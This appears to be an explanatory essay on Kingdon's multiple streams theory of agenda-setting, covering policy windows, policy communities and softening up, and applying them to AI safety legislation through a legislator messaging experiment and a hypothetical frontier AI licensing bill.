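# Policy windows and ready-made proposals: Kingdon's multiple streams theory and what it implies for AI safety policy

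## What Kingdon set out to explain

The multiple streams framework is a theory of why governments take up some subjects and proposals and leave others alone. It goes back to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984 after several years of interviewing people in and around the federal government. Kingdon argued that policy changes when advocates join three things that mostly develop separately: a problem that officials want to deal with, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a political situation that favours action. He called the short periods when advocates can join them policy windows.

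Kingdon's theory addresses why a proposal can circulate among specialists for decades, with the arguments for it hardly changing, and then become law within a few years. It also addresses why a problem that everyone in the field regards as serious can go without action through one administration after another. This pattern fits badly with the textbook picture, in which officials identify a problem, search for answers and choose the best one. Kingdon found examples of both sudden action and prolonged inaction in American health policy in the 1970s. In 1973 Congress passed a law promoting prepaid medical plans, which had existed since before the Second World War. Congress did not enact national health insurance, although it had far more public attention and President Jimmy Carter had campaigned on it.

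### Four years of interviews

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health or transportation policy in four yearly rounds, from 1976 to 1979. They included congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, consultants and researchers. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, puts the total at more than 240 participants. Kingdon reports 247 interviews, but he interviewed some people more than once, so there were fewer than 247 individuals. He asked what they and others in their field were most occupied with, and compared the answers from year to year so that he could track a subject's rise or decline without relying only on people's memories. The interviews also spanned a change of president, as Carter replaced Gerald Ford after the first round. Kingdon added 23 case studies, including some of changes that did not happen.

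The design is good at recording attention but weaker on causes, because interviews record what insiders believed had mattered, and two policy fields in one country over four years offer few comparisons. Kingdon does not seem to have been seeking a general theory. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that he wrote about agenda-setting in the United States, rarely returned to the model, and declined to present it in the standard handbook of policy theories. Another political scientist, Nikolaos Zahariadis, wrote that chapter, named the framework, applied it to Britain and France, and extended it to the decisions that follow agenda-setting.

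Kingdon separated two questions that earlier writers had often treated as one. The first is how a subject gets onto the agenda, meaning the list of subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. The second is where the alternatives come from, meaning the proposals officials then choose from. If the cost of medical care is on the agenda, for example, officials might regulate hospital charges, encourage competition between providers, extend public insurance, or leave things as they are. Nothing about the subject determines which of these they will consider.

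Kingdon separated the two questions because he found in his interviews that different people mattered for each. Presidents, their senior appointees and prominent members of Congress had the most influence over the agenda. The alternatives came mainly from career officials, congressional staff, academics, consultants and interest-group analysts, whom the public seldom hears of. A president can make hospital costs a national subject with one speech, but will then choose largely from proposals those specialists already have.

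An issue can reach the agenda, and a proposal can be among the alternatives considered, without a law being passed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "adoption" only for the later point at which government chooses one idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy. Kingdon's evidence mostly concerns what happens before that point, and it concerns timing more than deeper causes. Mucciaroni argues that the model is better at explaining when an item reaches the agenda than why it ever does, and gives the example of discrimination against gay people, which settled beliefs kept off the American agenda for decades regardless of what proposals were available or who won elections.

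### The garbage can model

Kingdon based the structure of his theory on *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* by Cohen, March and Olsen (1972). They described "organised anarchies", which are organisations whose members do not agree on what they want, do not fully understand how their organisation gets results, and drift in and out of its decisions. They thought every organisation was like this some of the time, and drew mainly on seven recent studies of universities.

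In such a place, they argued, problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities run through the organisation as four more or less independent streams, so decisions do not start from a problem and work towards a solution. A choice opportunity is an occasion when the organisation has to produce a decision, such as signing a contract or hiring someone, and it is the garbage can of the title. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they are carrying at the time, and the outcome depends a good deal on what else is in the can and who is standing near it. Solutions in particular can come before problems. The paper's example is the computer, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question". Somebody already has computers to promote and is looking for a use for them, so an organisation does not simply discover the computer when its payroll becomes unmanageable.

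Cohen and colleagues turned part of this into a computer simulation. Each run had ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems, and lasted twenty periods. Every problem attached to a choice raised the energy (roughly, people's time and effort) needed to make that choice. In each period, the decision makers put their energy into the open choice closest to completion, and the problems moved by the same rule. The organisation made a choice once the total energy put into it matched the energy required. Cohen and colleagues varied the workload, the distribution of energy, and the rules about which choices people and problems could go to, which gave 81 types of organisation. They ran each type with four orders of arrival, for 324 runs in all.

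On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved, because they could make a choice without solving a problem. Sometimes participants made a choice before any problem had become attached to it, which the paper calls oversight. Sometimes the attached problems moved to another choice, leaving a decision that was easy to make but resolved nothing. The paper calls this flight. Only 40 per cent of choices resolved problems. Even in such disorderly organisations, the rules made a difference. The share fell to 26 per cent where any problem could attach to any choice, and rose to 58 per cent where each problem could attach to only one designated choice.

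These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of any actual university. The simulation also contains no individual solutions. It represents them with a single number, 0.6, which multiplies everyone's energy in every period. Kingdon relied most on the idea that solutions exist before the problems people eventually attach them to, and support for that idea therefore comes from the paper's verbal argument and the studies of universities behind it.

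Kingdon kept the streams independent. In a passage quoted on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* course page, he wrote that each stream "has a life of its own", and that people promote solutions partly to keep their jobs or enlarge their units. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count six assumptions that his framework takes from the garbage can model, including shortage of time and ambiguity. Ambiguity here means that people can understand the same problem in more than one way.

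Kingdon moved the model from a single organisation to a national government and reduced the four streams to three. He kept the problem stream, turned solutions into the policy stream, and added a politics stream that covered much of what participants and choice opportunities had. He also put more weight on the "organised" half of "organised anarchy". In his account, specialists sift proposals by fairly stable criteria long before any politician looks at them. Someone usually joins a proposal to a problem deliberately, whereas in the simulation this depended on who and what happened to turn up at the same time.

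### One case: health maintenance organisations

One of Kingdon's cases was the federal government's adoption of the health maintenance organisation idea in the early 1970s. Such an organisation charges its members a fixed sum in advance and provides their medical care. An ordinary American doctor of the 1960s charged for each service and so earned more by doing more, while a prepaid plan has a reason to hold costs down. The case can illustrate most of the framework's terms.

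The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers have come to see as problems needing action. Many bad conditions are never seen this way. Policymakers came to see medical costs as a problem because the government had begun paying for the care of older and poorer Americans through Medicare and Medicaid, both created in 1965, and the bills were rising quickly. Officials in Richard Nixon's administration could see the trend in their own spending figures.

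Prepaid care had by then long been part of the policy stream, the proposals that specialists draft, discuss and revise whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. Kaiser Permanente had run a large prepaid plan in California for decades, and health economists and reform-minded doctors knew its record. Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" of biology. Ideas circulate through papers, hearings, bills and lunches. Most are dropped, and those that look new are usually combinations of existing ones.

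The politics stream covers who holds office, how interest groups line up, and the national mood as politicians perceive it. Nixon's officials wanted their own health initiative while Democrats, including Senator Edward Kennedy, were pressing for national health insurance. A plan that relied on private organisations competing for members suited a Republican administration better than public insurance did.

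Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minneapolis, brought these together. In February 1970 he met senior officials of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare and presented prepaid care, under the new name of health maintenance organisations, as a way to control costs. In Kingdon's terms Ellwood was a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money or reputation in promoting a proposal. At that meeting and afterwards he practised what Kingdon calls coupling, which means joining a proposal to a problem and to a favourable political moment. The policy window was the period in which he could do this, while the officials were worried about costs, wanted something to announce and had not yet settled on anything else.

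Nixon endorsed the idea in a message to Congress in February 1971, and signed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973. Prepaid care went from a conversation to presidential policy in about a year, which is hard to imagine if someone had first had to invent it and test it. The statute took almost three more years, during which Congress added requirements on benefits and enrolment that some of the idea's original supporters thought would cripple the new plans. The concept, the evidence and the advocate were in place beforehand, but much of the legal detail was not, so the dates support Kingdon's argument only in part. The events also came before Kingdon's first interviews, and he chose the case knowing how they had ended, so it illustrates his theory but doesn't test it.

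### The core hypothesis

Later scholars have tried to make the argument testable. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg quote a version from a 2023 chapter they wrote with Zahariadis. In that version, the agenda is more likely to change if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change.

Some readers find a stronger claim than "more likely" in the 1984 book. Mucciaroni takes Kingdon to be stating necessary conditions, so that an item cannot reach the agenda without a recognised problem, an available solution and a political opportunity. On that reading, one clear counterexample would refute the theory. To test the probabilistic reading, a researcher has to compare how often agendas change with and without each condition, which requires studying cases where nothing changed as well as successes. The researcher also has to decide whether a stream was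 "ready" without knowing the result, since otherwise the streams will appear ready in every success and unready in every failure.

For people who write proposals, the condition that matters most is the readiness of the policy stream. Kingdon argues that attention shifts faster than workable proposals can be developed. Specialists have to find out whether an idea is practical, what it costs and who will object, and the people who must eventually accept it need time to get used to it. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, write that policy entrepreneurs deal with this mismatch by developing solutions before the problems draw attention. Kingdon writes, as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". On this account, by the time officials turn to a subject, it is too late to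 start developing a proposal, and they will take one that already exists or move on to something else.

The claim could be wrong if windows stay open longer than Kingdon thought, or if officials can put together an acceptable proposal in weeks when they have to. Years of preparation might also matter less when the change is large. Cairney and Jones contrast Kingdon on this point with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose punctuated equilibrium theory describes long stretches of stability broken by sudden shifts. In some of those shifts, a proposal moves to a part of government that isn't committed to the existing policy, so a radical idea can succeed without the slow process of acceptance that Kingdon observed in health and transportation.

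## How a proposal becomes ready

Paul Ellwood could offer Nixon's officials a worked-out idea in 1970 because doctors and economists had been arguing about prepaid care for decades. Kingdon used the term "policy community" for the officials, researchers, advocates and consultants who develop proposals in one field. Many stay in it for their whole careers, while presidents and committee chairs come and go.

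Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, count a person as a member of a policy community if he or she contributes ideas that other members know about. By this test, a professor with an excellent plan is not a member until others in the field know about it. Some communities are easy to identify because their members have a meeting place. In the 1990s, supporters of Scottish devolution met in the Scottish Constitutional Convention, and its proceedings show how their scheme changed. For the failed attempt of the 1970s, the political scientist Michael Münter had to identify the community from government papers, party reports and bills.

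### From many ideas to a short list

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that many solutions began as answers to some other problem, or because an agency needed to justify its work or a candidate needed something to campaign on. The ideas in Kingdon's study were mostly domestic, but later researchers have often found ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, the European Union and Britain adopted tobacco controls that specialists had developed internationally.

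Someone with an idea then tries it out on colleagues. An economist may point out that hospitals could dodge the proposed charge, or a budget official may notice that the plan counts the same savings twice, and the proposer revises it. Like most ideas that look new, Ellwood's plan combined older ones: prepayment, group medical practice, and the argument that plans competing for members would hold down costs.

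Kingdon thought that argument mattered more than bargaining at this stage. People in the politics stream trade concessions for support, while those in the policy stream mostly have to persuade one another. Kingdon, as quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, insisted that the content of ideas was more than "mere smokescreens or rationalizations". After enough persuasion, a few proposals stand out as the ones to take seriously, though members of the policy community need not agree on which is best. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a guide for advocacy evaluators, warns that getting a proposal onto this short list takes time and many different tactics.

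Kingdon showed little interest in who had an idea first. The ideas in his cases had no typical source; one came from a civil servant, others from an academic or a senator's aide. Tracing an idea backwards also has no natural stopping point, since Ellwood drew on Kaiser Permanente's example and there had been prepaid plans before Kaiser's. More importantly, knowing who invented an idea would not explain the timing. Prepaid care was available in both 1950 and 1970, but senior officials wanted it only in 1970. An explanation has to show why people who had ignored an idea began to take it seriously. For the same reason, Kingdon objected to the phrase "an idea whose time has come", which suggests that a good enough idea will overcome any obstacle.

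People judge a proposal partly by who it comes from, so its origin and its reception aren't entirely separate. Consumer groups, for example, will be less receptive to a plan for regulating hospital charges if the hospitals' own association wrote it.

### Tight and loose communities

How quickly ideas move depends partly on how closely a community's members are connected. Kingdon noticed that health specialists formed a tighter group than transportation specialists, who were split among railways, roads, aviation and shipping and often knew little of one another's work.

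*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (Durant and Diehl, 1989) extended Kingdon's work to foreign policy and separated how quickly an idea rises from how new it is. A new idea can rise quickly or slowly, and so can a small extension of an old one. Zahariadis applied this distinction to privatisation in Britain and Germany, and linked it to how integrated a policy community is. An integrated community is small and hard to enter, has plenty of administrative capacity, and tends to seek consensus. A less integrated one is large, open and competitive. In less integrated communities, he argued, a new idea can rise quickly, and people then spend years making minor adjustments to it. In integrated communities, it takes a long time for a new idea to be considered, but once members accept it, further versions advance quickly.

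Two countries and one family of policies are weak evidence for a general rule. If the rule holds, how people should prepare depends on the policy community. Winning over a few established members of a tight community takes time, so an outsider who starts when a crisis hits has little chance. An outsider has a better chance in a loose community, but so does anyone with a rival idea.

### People attached to a tool

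Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, think Kingdon treated the policy community too much as a single body. They divide it into experts who share an understanding of a problem, coalitions that fight to get their choices adopted, and instrument constituencies, which are networks of people attached to one policy tool, whatever problem it is used on.

The term comes from Jan-Peter Voss and Arno Simons, who studied emissions trading, in which a government caps total pollution and lets companies buy and sell permits within the cap. Its supporters included environmental economists, consultants, think tanks and businesses that expected to make money in permit markets. They were united by their support for the tool, which also offered some of them a career, and they did not need to agree on why pollution mattered or even care much about it.

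Such a group can keep a proposal ready through years when no government wants it. Its members refine the design, teach officials how it works, collect stories of its success, and look for new problems it might apply to. Mukherjee and Howlett expect them to be busiest while officials are drafting options, to step back while politicians decide, and to return when the government has to run and evaluate the policy. But a well-organised constituency can get its tool adopted where another would have worked better. Mukherjee and Howlett offer all this as a scheme for others to test. They accept that one person can belong to several of these groups, and that researchers would have to find out how much the groups overlap in each case.

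### Softening up

A proposal that specialists like can still startle everyone else. Softening up is the long process of making it familiar and acceptable before there is a chance to pass it. Kingdon distinguished three audiences: the policy community, the general public, and the more specialised publics that a proposal would affect, such as hospital managers or trucking firms. He thought a proposal introduced without this preparation would probably fail even at a favourable moment.

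A paper gives other specialists a chance to find mistakes in a proposal. At a hearing, agencies and interest groups have to state their objections on the record, where the drafters can answer them. A politician can use a speech to see whether anyone outside the field responds. A sponsor can also introduce a trial bill without expecting it to pass, which forces the drafters to settle definitions and shows them who will oppose it. The sponsor can then introduce an amended version in the next Congress.

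Specialists also have to put the proposal into terms that politicians can use. Brookings describes research by Valin and Huitema on European Union water policy, where experts moved back and forth between what would work technically and what was politically practical, revising as they went. Valin and Huitema call this transcoding.

This exposure also gives opponents time to organise. Brookings reports that some policy entrepreneurs build a broad coalition to spread an idea but draft the proposal in a small, closed group that keeps opponents out. Others introduce a reform in small steps, so that decision-makers have committed to several pieces before they can see the whole. These tactics may avoid an early fight, but they also lose some of the benefit of softening up, because people who first see a proposal when it is nearly law have had no time to get used to it.

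#### An experiment with state legislators

Most of the evidence on softening up comes from interviews and case studies, which make it hard to tell whether the speeches and papers changed anyone's mind. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on a small part of the process. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages, all inviting them to a webinar on AI that December.

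Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral information with a fact sheet. Schiff and Schiff also varied whether the message stressed economic and geopolitical questions or social and ethical ones. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

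Legislators who received a story were about 30 per cent more likely to engage than the control group, and expert information did about as well. Economic and ethical messages were equally effective in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law were more likely to engage than those in states that had, which is encouraging for anyone trying to soften up legislators. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall, which is less encouraging because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need outside information most.

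The experiment gives good evidence that the content of a message can affect whether a legislator looks at it, but much weaker evidence about later adoption. The 30 per cent is a relative increase. If four in every hundred legislators in the control group had engaged, it would mean about one more in every hundred. The control email also had no story or fact sheet about AI to click on, so part of the difference may reflect having something to open. Most importantly, clicking takes almost no effort and doesn't commit a legislator to anything. A legislator may read about facial recognition and then oppose every bill on it, and a staff member may have done the clicking.

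The result also may not hold today. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had settled views on AI. Early AI policymaking looked bipartisan, but Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines whether that is changing, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Equal interest in an email also does not mean equal influence on the agenda. Brookings cites another study by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers' agendas on the economic side of AI but not the ethical side.

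A stronger test would measure support for actual bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) came closer to this by randomly choosing which state legislators received research on proposals already before them. Even so, one legislator's support does not mean a bill has a majority.

### The criteria for survival

Cairney and Zahariadis list five criteria that Kingdon found specialists using to sift proposals.

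Technical feasibility means that the proposal would work if the government carried it out. Zahariadis found that feasibility was less of an obstacle to privatising telecommunications in Britain than to privatising the railways. The government could sell British Telecom in 1984 more or less as it stood. To sell the railways, it had to decide who would own the track, who would run trains on it and what they would pay each other, and the sale came roughly a decade later. A proposal fails this test when it offers a principle but no answers to questions like these.

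A proposal must also fit the values of the policy community. Some economists have argued for years that paying kidney donors would shorten waiting lists. US federal law has banned the trade since 1984, and many doctors and ethicists think it is wrong to buy organs at all. Better estimates of how many kidneys payment would produce do not address that objection.

The third criterion is tolerable cost. An expensive idea often survives in a smaller version. The national health insurance plan that Carter sent to Congress in 1979 would have started with protection against very large medical bills and left fuller coverage for later.

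Public acquiescence means that the public, or the part of it affected by a proposal, will put up with the proposal, even if they aren't enthusiastic. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover catastrophic illness and charged better-off older people an extra premium to pay for it. The sponsors had misjudged this fairly small group, many of whom were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

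Finally, there must be a reasonable chance that elected decision-makers will be receptive. Specialists will put aside even a workable, affordable plan for public health insurance if they expect the president to veto it and Congress to let the veto stand.

Specialists have to predict a proposal's cost and how the public and politicians will react to it, and they can be too optimistic or too cautious. If they are too cautious, they discard a proposal that politicians would have accepted, and nobody discovers the mistake. Predictions about politicians can also go out of date suddenly, while a gap in a proposal's technical design remains until someone fixes it.

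### When the stream is ready

Herweg and colleagues turn the criteria into a rule that researchers can apply. The policy stream is ready if at least one available alternative meets them, even if the community doesn't agree on that alternative. They use four criteria, leaving out public acquiescence and dealing with the national mood in the politics stream instead.

The rule improves on calling a stream "ripe" after the event, but it still leaves much to judgement because it sets no threshold for how acceptable values and costs must be. It also blurs the line between the policy and politics streams. If receptive politicians are part of what makes the policy stream ready, a friendly new government improves both, and a researcher may count one cause twice. Hearing records, cost estimates and drafts from before the window opened can at least show what specialists believed at the time.

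Having a proposal ready may also help put a problem on the agenda. Cairney and Zahariadis, drawing on Kingdon, argue that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know a solution exists. Officials have little reason to dwell on a problem they can do nothing about.

#### An illustration: a frontier AI licensing bill

Suppose a member of Congress introduces a bill that requires companies to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems. The answers below are only illustrative.

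To make the bill technically feasible, the drafters have to specify which models it covers. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to write, but it could miss a smaller model that gains dangerous abilities in other ways. The drafters also have to specify what a company must show to get a licence. If the bill requires proof that a model is "safe" and no available test can provide it, the agency would have to refuse everyone or make up its own standard. A narrower version could require named tests for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and set a deadline for the agency's decision. The sponsor would still need to show that the agency could hire people who can judge the results.

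A proposal can also conflict with values in the policy community. Some specialists think requiring a licence for a powerful model is as reasonable as requiring approval for a new drug. Others object in principle to making developers ask permission before they publish software, or expect large companies to use the licence to keep out small ones. An exemption for academic researchers might satisfy some of these critics, but it would do little for those who object in principle.

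The agency's budget may be the easy part of the cost, since licence fees could cover much of it. Delays for companies, and any advantage foreign competitors gain from them, are more contentious. The drafters need estimates of both, because opponents will bring their own.

The public may favour AI regulation in general and hardly notice this bill. But a survey answer about regulation is weak evidence of how people would react if the agency delayed a product they wanted, or how software developers would react if they thought the rules covered them. To find out, the sponsor would have to ask those groups about the actual terms.

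Suppose the bill passes all of these tests, but the relevant committee chair refuses to create a new agency. The bill then fails on receptiveness. A weaker bill, which only requires companies to publish their safety tests, might meet every criterion. By the rule of Herweg and colleagues, the policy stream would then be ready, though not for licensing. If a crisis came that month, Congress would probably take up the disclosure bill instead of the licensing bill. If an election replaced the chair first, the licensing bill could become ready almost at once, provided its supporters had already settled the thresholds and tests.

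## What opens a policy window, and what closes it

In the licensing example, either a crisis or an election could give a bill its chance. Kingdon thought most windows were of these two kinds. A problem window opens when something draws officials' attention to a problem. A political window opens when the people in government change, or when politicians come to believe that the public wants something different. Kingdon took the metaphor from spaceflight. Steffen Brunner, who applied the framework to German emissions trading, explains in a passage quoted on the web page *Policy Windows* that a mission that misses its launch window must wait for the next suitable alignment.

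Writers on the framework define an open window differently. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter in an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, says a window opens only when the three streams unite. By that definition, nearly everything an advocate needs is already in place when a window opens, so hardly any window could go unused. Herweg and colleagues date the opening from a change in the problem or politics stream, such as a disaster or an election, whether or not anyone has a proposal ready. Their version is more useful for testing the theory because researchers can look for windows that opened but led to no policy change.

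### Problem windows

Kingdon found that officials mostly learn about problems from indicators, focusing events and feedback. An indicator is a regularly measured figure, such as Medicare spending or an index of housing affordability, and it attracts attention mainly when it changes. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, often a disaster, though Herweg and colleagues also count personal experiences and symbols. In Arkansas, for example, leading politicians' own weight-related health problems helped persuade them that childhood obesity needed action. Knut, a polar bear born in Berlin Zoo, became a symbol of global warming. Feedback is information about how an existing programme is working. It may come from a formal evaluation, or from civil servants who run the programme and see that it isn't working as intended.

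Officials hear about far more problems than they can deal with. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015) argued in *Straightening the three streams* that leaders are much more likely to attend to a condition that puts their re-election at risk. Zohlnhöfer later applied this to Germany, where Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had promised to bring unemployment down to a specific number, but his government took up the issue only about half a year before the 2002 election. Zohlnhöfer used statements by Peter Hartz, who led the commission that worked out the reforms, to argue that Schröder feared losing if he did nothing.

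A scandal could also explain the timing. Early in 2002, federal auditors found that the national employment office had greatly overstated how many people it was placing in jobs, and the government set up Hartz's commission within weeks. The scandal was itself a focusing event, so we can't tell from this case how much the approaching election contributed.

The re-election condition also fits some officials better than others. Second-term American presidents can't seek re-election and civil servants aren't elected, though both may worry about their party or their programme. Researchers also need evidence from the time showing what leaders feared, and can't infer those fears from the government's decision to act.

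### Political windows

An election can replace a president, thousands of appointees and the chairs of congressional committees within a few months. Herweg and colleagues also include smaller changes, such as the replacement of a single minister, which may open a window for just one subject. They do not include changes among interest groups. Kingdon found that these groups mostly try to block or amend proposals already on the agenda, and seldom set the agenda themselves.

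A shift in the national mood can open a political window without a change of personnel. But politicians can misjudge the mood, and Zohlnhöfer found, mostly from memoirs, that key figures in the German labour reforms misjudged it. A window might therefore open because politicians wrongly believe the mood has shifted, and close when they discover their mistake.

Political windows also vary in size. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’* uses the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, then under military rule, to argue that windows may be harder to exploit than the well-known success stories suggest. A new administration may be willing to try a different approach to one question without wanting to reopen the larger policy around it.

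### Why windows close

SuperSummary's study guide to Kingdon's book gives three of his reasons why policy windows close: people may feel that they have dealt with the problem, they may have failed to get a decision and be unwilling to spend more time on it, or the event that opened the window may pass. Kingdon also described windows that close because the interested officials have left or because nobody had an acceptable proposal.

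Passing a law can therefore close a window, just as failing to pass one can. Suppose Congress enacts the disclosure bill from the earlier example. Its members can now tell voters that they have acted on AI, and supporters of licensing may wait years for the subject to return. Those supporters could have opposed the weaker bill, but then they might have ended up with nothing. Kingdon's theory identifies this risk but doesn't show which choice is better.

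Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows for major change open, but that most close before anyone can exploit them. They do not give a count, which would require a list of openings compiled without regard to what happened next.

### Spillover from one subject to another

Success on one subject can open a window for a similar one, an effect Kingdon called spillover. He conducted his transportation interviews while Congress was deregulating the airlines. In 1978 it voted to phase out federal control of fares and routes, and in 1980 it loosened federal control of trucking and railways. By then supporters of deregulation had a precedent and a coalition that had already won once. Politicians had also seen that the issue could be popular, and they seek to repeat what SuperSummary calls "a winning formula".

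Shared causes could explain part of this sequence. Inflation was high in the late 1970s, and economists had been criticising regulation in all three industries for years. Trucking deregulation might have passed around 1980 even without the airline law. The order of events fits Kingdon's account, but it doesn't rule out this simpler one.

### Howlett's test of predictability

Kingdon wrote that policy windows "sometimes open with great predictability", as when a law comes up for renewal, although others open unpredictably, as when an airliner crashes. Howlett tested this idea in Canada in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998). He divided political and problem windows by how institutionalised they were, meaning how far established procedures determined when they opened. He expected the more institutionalised of the four resulting types to occur more often.

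Howlett counted the mentions of six subjects recorded in Canadian House of Commons indexes between 1977 and 1992: Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, acid rain, the nuclear industry and capital punishment. He grouped the counts into 183 periods of 30 days and compared them with press coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of elections, budgets, throne speeches (which set out the government's programme at the start of a parliamentary session) and first ministers' conferences (meetings of the prime minister and the provincial premiers).

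| Window type | What opens it | What Howlett tested | What he found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine political | A scheduled event, such as a budget | Whether mentions rose around scheduled events | Some link for all six subjects |
| Discretionary political | A politician's decision to raise a subject | Whether mentions followed press coverage, crime or unemployment | A link with press coverage for capital punishment, and a weak one with crime for drugs |
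| Spillover problem | A related subject already under discussion | Whether mentions of paired subjects rose together | A strong link between Native affairs and the constitution, a weak one between acid rain and nuclear power, none between drugs and capital punishment |
| Random problem | An unexpected event or crisis | Whether mentions over time resembled random noise | No sign of randomness |

Howlett concluded that the most institutionalised windows occurred much more often than the least institutionalised, and that random windows were rare. He measured whether mentions of a subject rose and fell together with something else rather than counting windows, so his results don't provide a ratio of scheduled to random windows.

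Howlett's evidence for routine windows is real but modest. The correlations between throne speeches and the six subjects ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation for any scheduled event was 0.27, between first ministers' conferences and the constitution, so the conferences account for about 7 per cent (0.27 squared) of the variation in mentions. Howlett treated anything above 0.072 as significant, and 15 of his 18 correlations with throne speeches, conferences and budgets meet that standard. Eight meet the conventional 95 per cent threshold, which is about 0.145 for 183 observations. Chance alone would produce about one, so scheduled events probably did matter for some subjects. Part of the effect may be trivial, though, because a throne speech opens a session, and members of Parliament talk more about every subject when Parliament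 is sitting.

For elections, Howlett combined the mentions of all six subjects. Mentions were higher in the run-up to an election and just afterwards, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.21.

The finding that random windows are rare is much weaker. Howlett looked for cycles in the mentions of each subject, reasoning that random openings would leave no regular pattern. But if Parliament discusses an unpredictable nuclear accident for four months, mentions in neighbouring months will resemble one another, and the series will no longer look like random noise. Summer recesses would also add a yearly cycle. The period Howlett studied included the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and his method could not have identified either as the start of a window.

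The other two results are also uncertain. Drug mentions rose seven months after crime did, with a correlation of 0.21, but the correlation at six months was −0.24, so coincidence is a likely explanation. The strong link between Native affairs and the constitution, at 0.52, may partly reflect double counting. Canada was negotiating over Aboriginal rights as part of its constitution in those years, so one debate could appear under both headings. Stuart Soroka published a critique of Howlett's agenda-setting studies in 1999, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue.

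Howlett pointed out that studies of government spending had found little sign of an election cycle. He suggested that subjects may come up on a regular schedule and then disappear before the government does anything about them. If so, an advocate can predict when politicians will be willing to discuss a subject, but can't assume they will be willing to legislate.

### What advocates can know ahead

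American advocates can predict some policy windows years in advance. The country elects its House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. The federal budget year starts on 1 October. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, and members regularly attach other measures to it. Many laws also have an expiry date, so Congress has to renew them, change them or let them lapse.

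Knowing when a deadline or election will occur is not enough to predict its outcome. When the 2018 farm law expired in September 2023, Congress extended it for a year instead of writing a new one, and then extended it again. Groups that had prepared amendments for 2023 had correctly predicted the deadline, but not when Congress would write a new law. Similarly, everyone knows when the next presidential election will be, but not who will win or which issues the winner will care about.

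People can often foresee the kind of disaster but not its date. Seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake in California over the next thirty years, but nobody can predict the year. Scandals, resignations and sudden deaths are even harder to predict. An advocate can still prepare a proposal for a type of event that is likely to happen eventually, as long as the proposal doesn't depend on details that only the event will reveal.

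### Which disasters change agendas

A large disaster can leave the policy agenda mostly unchanged. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He called them potential focusing events because nobody can tell at the time whether they will change what officials work on. To qualify, an event had to be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm also had to fall mainly on a particular place or group, and the public and officials had to learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland then examined news coverage and congressional testimony.

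Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy homes and kill people, and hurricanes strike the United States more often. But Birkland found an organised community of seismologists and engineers around earthquakes, and each earthquake gave them a chance to argue for more research and safer buildings. In 1977 Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the hearings that followed them dealt mainly with relief for the affected areas.

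The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had attracted enormous attention, but organised groups disagreed about what it showed. Opponents of nuclear power saw proof that reactors were dangerous, while the industry replied that the plant had contained nearly all the radiation. The accident led to tighter supervision of reactors, but Congress did not reach a comparable agreement.

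An organised group can keep pressing officials after reporters have moved on, and can offer them options besides paying for repairs. It will also have spent years describing the danger. This fits Kingdon's remark, quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, that events mostly hold attention when they reinforce a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

Four types of disaster are too few to isolate the effect of organisation. Earthquakes threaten California most, which has the largest delegation in Congress. Experts may also have organised because earlier earthquakes had given them money and attention, in which case past windows helped create the group that used the later ones. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields. Birkland's definition also suits an earthquake better than a pandemic, which develops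 over weeks or months and causes harm for years.

### Crises and electoral mandates

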